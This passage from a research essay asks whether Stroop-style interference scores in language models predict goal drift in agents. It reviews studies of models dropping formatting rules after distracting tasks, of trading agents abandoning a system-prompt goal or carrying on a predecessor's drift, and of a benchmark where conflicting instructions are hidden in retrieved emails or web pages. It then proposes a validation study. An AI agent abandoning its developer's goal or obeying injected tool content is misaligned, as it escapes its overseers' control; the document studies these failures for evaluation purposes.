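Laboratory control tasks are still very different from the instructions people give chatbots. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested more similar instructions, inspired by research on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The prompts asked for a piece of writing with a formatting rule, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal then added another task, such as a trivia question, a maths problem or an article to summarise, and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the rule.

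Without extra maths problems, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rule in 86 to 89 percent of answers. Adding one problem lowered this to 79 to 84 percent, and adding five lowered it to 67 to 72 percent, although the five-problem figures are imprecise.

Compliance fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the answer. With one maths problem added, compliance with the required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and 17 points in each of the other models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal argues that a ban applies at every word, whereas the model has to produce a closing phrase after writing hundreds of tokens about something else.

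There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so a 17-point drop equals one prompt failing in every run. The explanation also does not easily account for the rule to write in capitals, which applies throughout the answer, yet compliance with it fell by 17 to 22 points. Some failures may also be misunderstandings. A model could end its essay with the required phrase and then solve the maths problem underneath. The program would mark this as wrong, although the model had remembered the phrase and applied it to the essay alone.

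Mittal also reports that a reminder restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. But the version with the reminder also dropped the original writing task and put the rule under a prominent label, so the answers were shorter and easier. A separate experiment with several rules at once compared matched prompts with and without a reminder, and the average gain was only 2 to 6 points.

A closing phrase and a Stroop list make different demands on a model:

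| | Stroop list | Required closing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | At every item | Once, at the end |
| Competing answer | Visible on every incongruent item | Usually none |
| Cue to apply the rule | Each new word | The model has to notice that it is finishing |
| Other work in between | Very little | Writing, arithmetic or summarising |
| Typical failure | Reading the word | Leaving the phrase out |

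If models fail both the Stroop task and the closing-phrase task because an instruction loses influence as text accumulates, we should expect their scores on the two to agree. If Stroop errors come mainly from words that override a goal that is still active, there is little reason to expect agreement, because nothing in the closing-phrase task competes with the required phrase in the same way.

### Agents that drift from their goal

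An agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, can face both demands at once. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the developer's text at the start of the conversation, set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. In one version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while, then return to the original goal by itself. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the original goal after 16 rounds of pursuing profit.

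To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Like the n-back experiments with inserted answers, these results suggest that agents copy their earlier behaviour, and that this matters more than distance from the instruction. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

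Each agent also had to state its goal at the end. GPT-4o mini stated a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of the runs that combined a goal switch with pressure from messages, so the runs with those answers don't count as goal neglect.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, all since overtaken. They scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

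An agent with 80 percent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept its score close to zero over 30 steps of messages urging the agent to abandon profit.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent that looks reliable when it works from its own history can therefore still drift when it takes over from an agent that made mistakes.

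Menon and colleagues then gave the same models a simpler test, so their study is the closest to a validation study so far. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, and the next message, from the user, told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in the other experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. The researchers conclude that following the system prompt in a direct conflict poorly predicts resistance to drift.

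The study can't estimate that relationship precisely because it covers only eight model versions from four companies. Obeying the user's message also doesn't prove that an agent has lost its goal, since the agent may be treating the newer instruction as the one that takes priority.

A larger study found much closer agreement between two tests that resemble each other. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user asked for something the system prompt forbade. In others, the conflicting instruction was hidden in material the model had retrieved with a tool, such as an email or a web page. Models kept to the higher-priority instruction 84.6 percent of the time in the user conflicts and 69.6 percent in the tool conflicts, and the two scores correlated at 0.83.

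Even so, Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7 percent on the user conflicts and only 61.2 percent on the tool conflicts. The correlation also partly reflects differences in general ability, which the reported figure doesn't adjust for. Commercial models averaged higher than open-weight ones on both kinds of conflict.

No published study appears to have compared any of these scores with Stroop or flanker interference in the same models.

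### A study that could settle it

The study needs many models because each model provides one point in a correlation. A reasonable target would be about 50 models from at least 20 families, covering a wide range of sizes and including some current commercial systems. Versions of one model with reasoning on and off should count as related, not independent.

It also needs several outcomes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no general criterion for goal maintenance and that the proposed measures are not standardised. Each task should have a matched version that makes similar demands without the main source of difficulty:

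| Task | Difficult version | Matched version |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured words | GREEN in red ink | "chair" in red ink |
| Letter flanker | Flankers assigned to the other response | Flankers assigned to no response |
| Closing phrase | Due after a long answer | Due after one sentence |
| Trading agent | Takes over from an agent that drifted | Takes over from an agent that kept to the goal |
| Conflicting instructions | User contradicts the system prompt | User's request agrees with it |

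For the last task, the tester can also vary how many harmless turns come before the conflict. Kariyappa and Suh used 0, 4 or 8 in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). The prompt for the closing phrase should say that the phrase comes after everything else, to avoid the ambiguity in Mittal's test.

General ability can be measured with the matched versions and a few ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The tester then calculates a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree among models of equal ability. If *r* is the correlation between resistance to interference and resistance to drift, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with general ability, then

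partial correlation = (*r* − *a* × *b*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

Suppose *r* is 0.60. If *a* and *b* are both 0.75, the partial correlation is only 0.09, and the Stroop test adds almost nothing to a general benchmark. If both are 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.52, and the test adds a good deal. Controlling for a noisy measure of ability removes too little of ability's influence, so the tester should combine several benchmarks.

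Before collecting any data, the tester should check that each score is reliable across different items and wordings, then write down what would count as failure. One reasonable rule is that the probe fails if the 95 percent interval for the partial correlation lies entirely below 0.3. With 50 independent models, an estimate of zero would have an interval from about −0.28 to 0.28, so the probe would just meet the rule for failure. If models within a family were so alike that the panel gave only as much information as 23 independent models, the interval would run from −0.42 to 0.42, and the study would be inconclusive.

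The tester should also use data from the other families to predict each family's drift, as Hou and colleagues did with their task scores. One set of predictions should use general ability alone, and a second should add Stroop interference. Digit span can serve as a comparison because it involves no competing answer. If adding digit span improves the predictions as much as adding Stroop interference does, the Stroop score has no special connection with keeping to a goal.

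Finally, the tester can use the reminder test to estimate lost goals and lost competitions separately for each model. If only lost competitions predict drift, the Stroop task may still be a useful warning sign for agents, but it would measure how susceptible they are to distractors rather than how well they maintain a goal.
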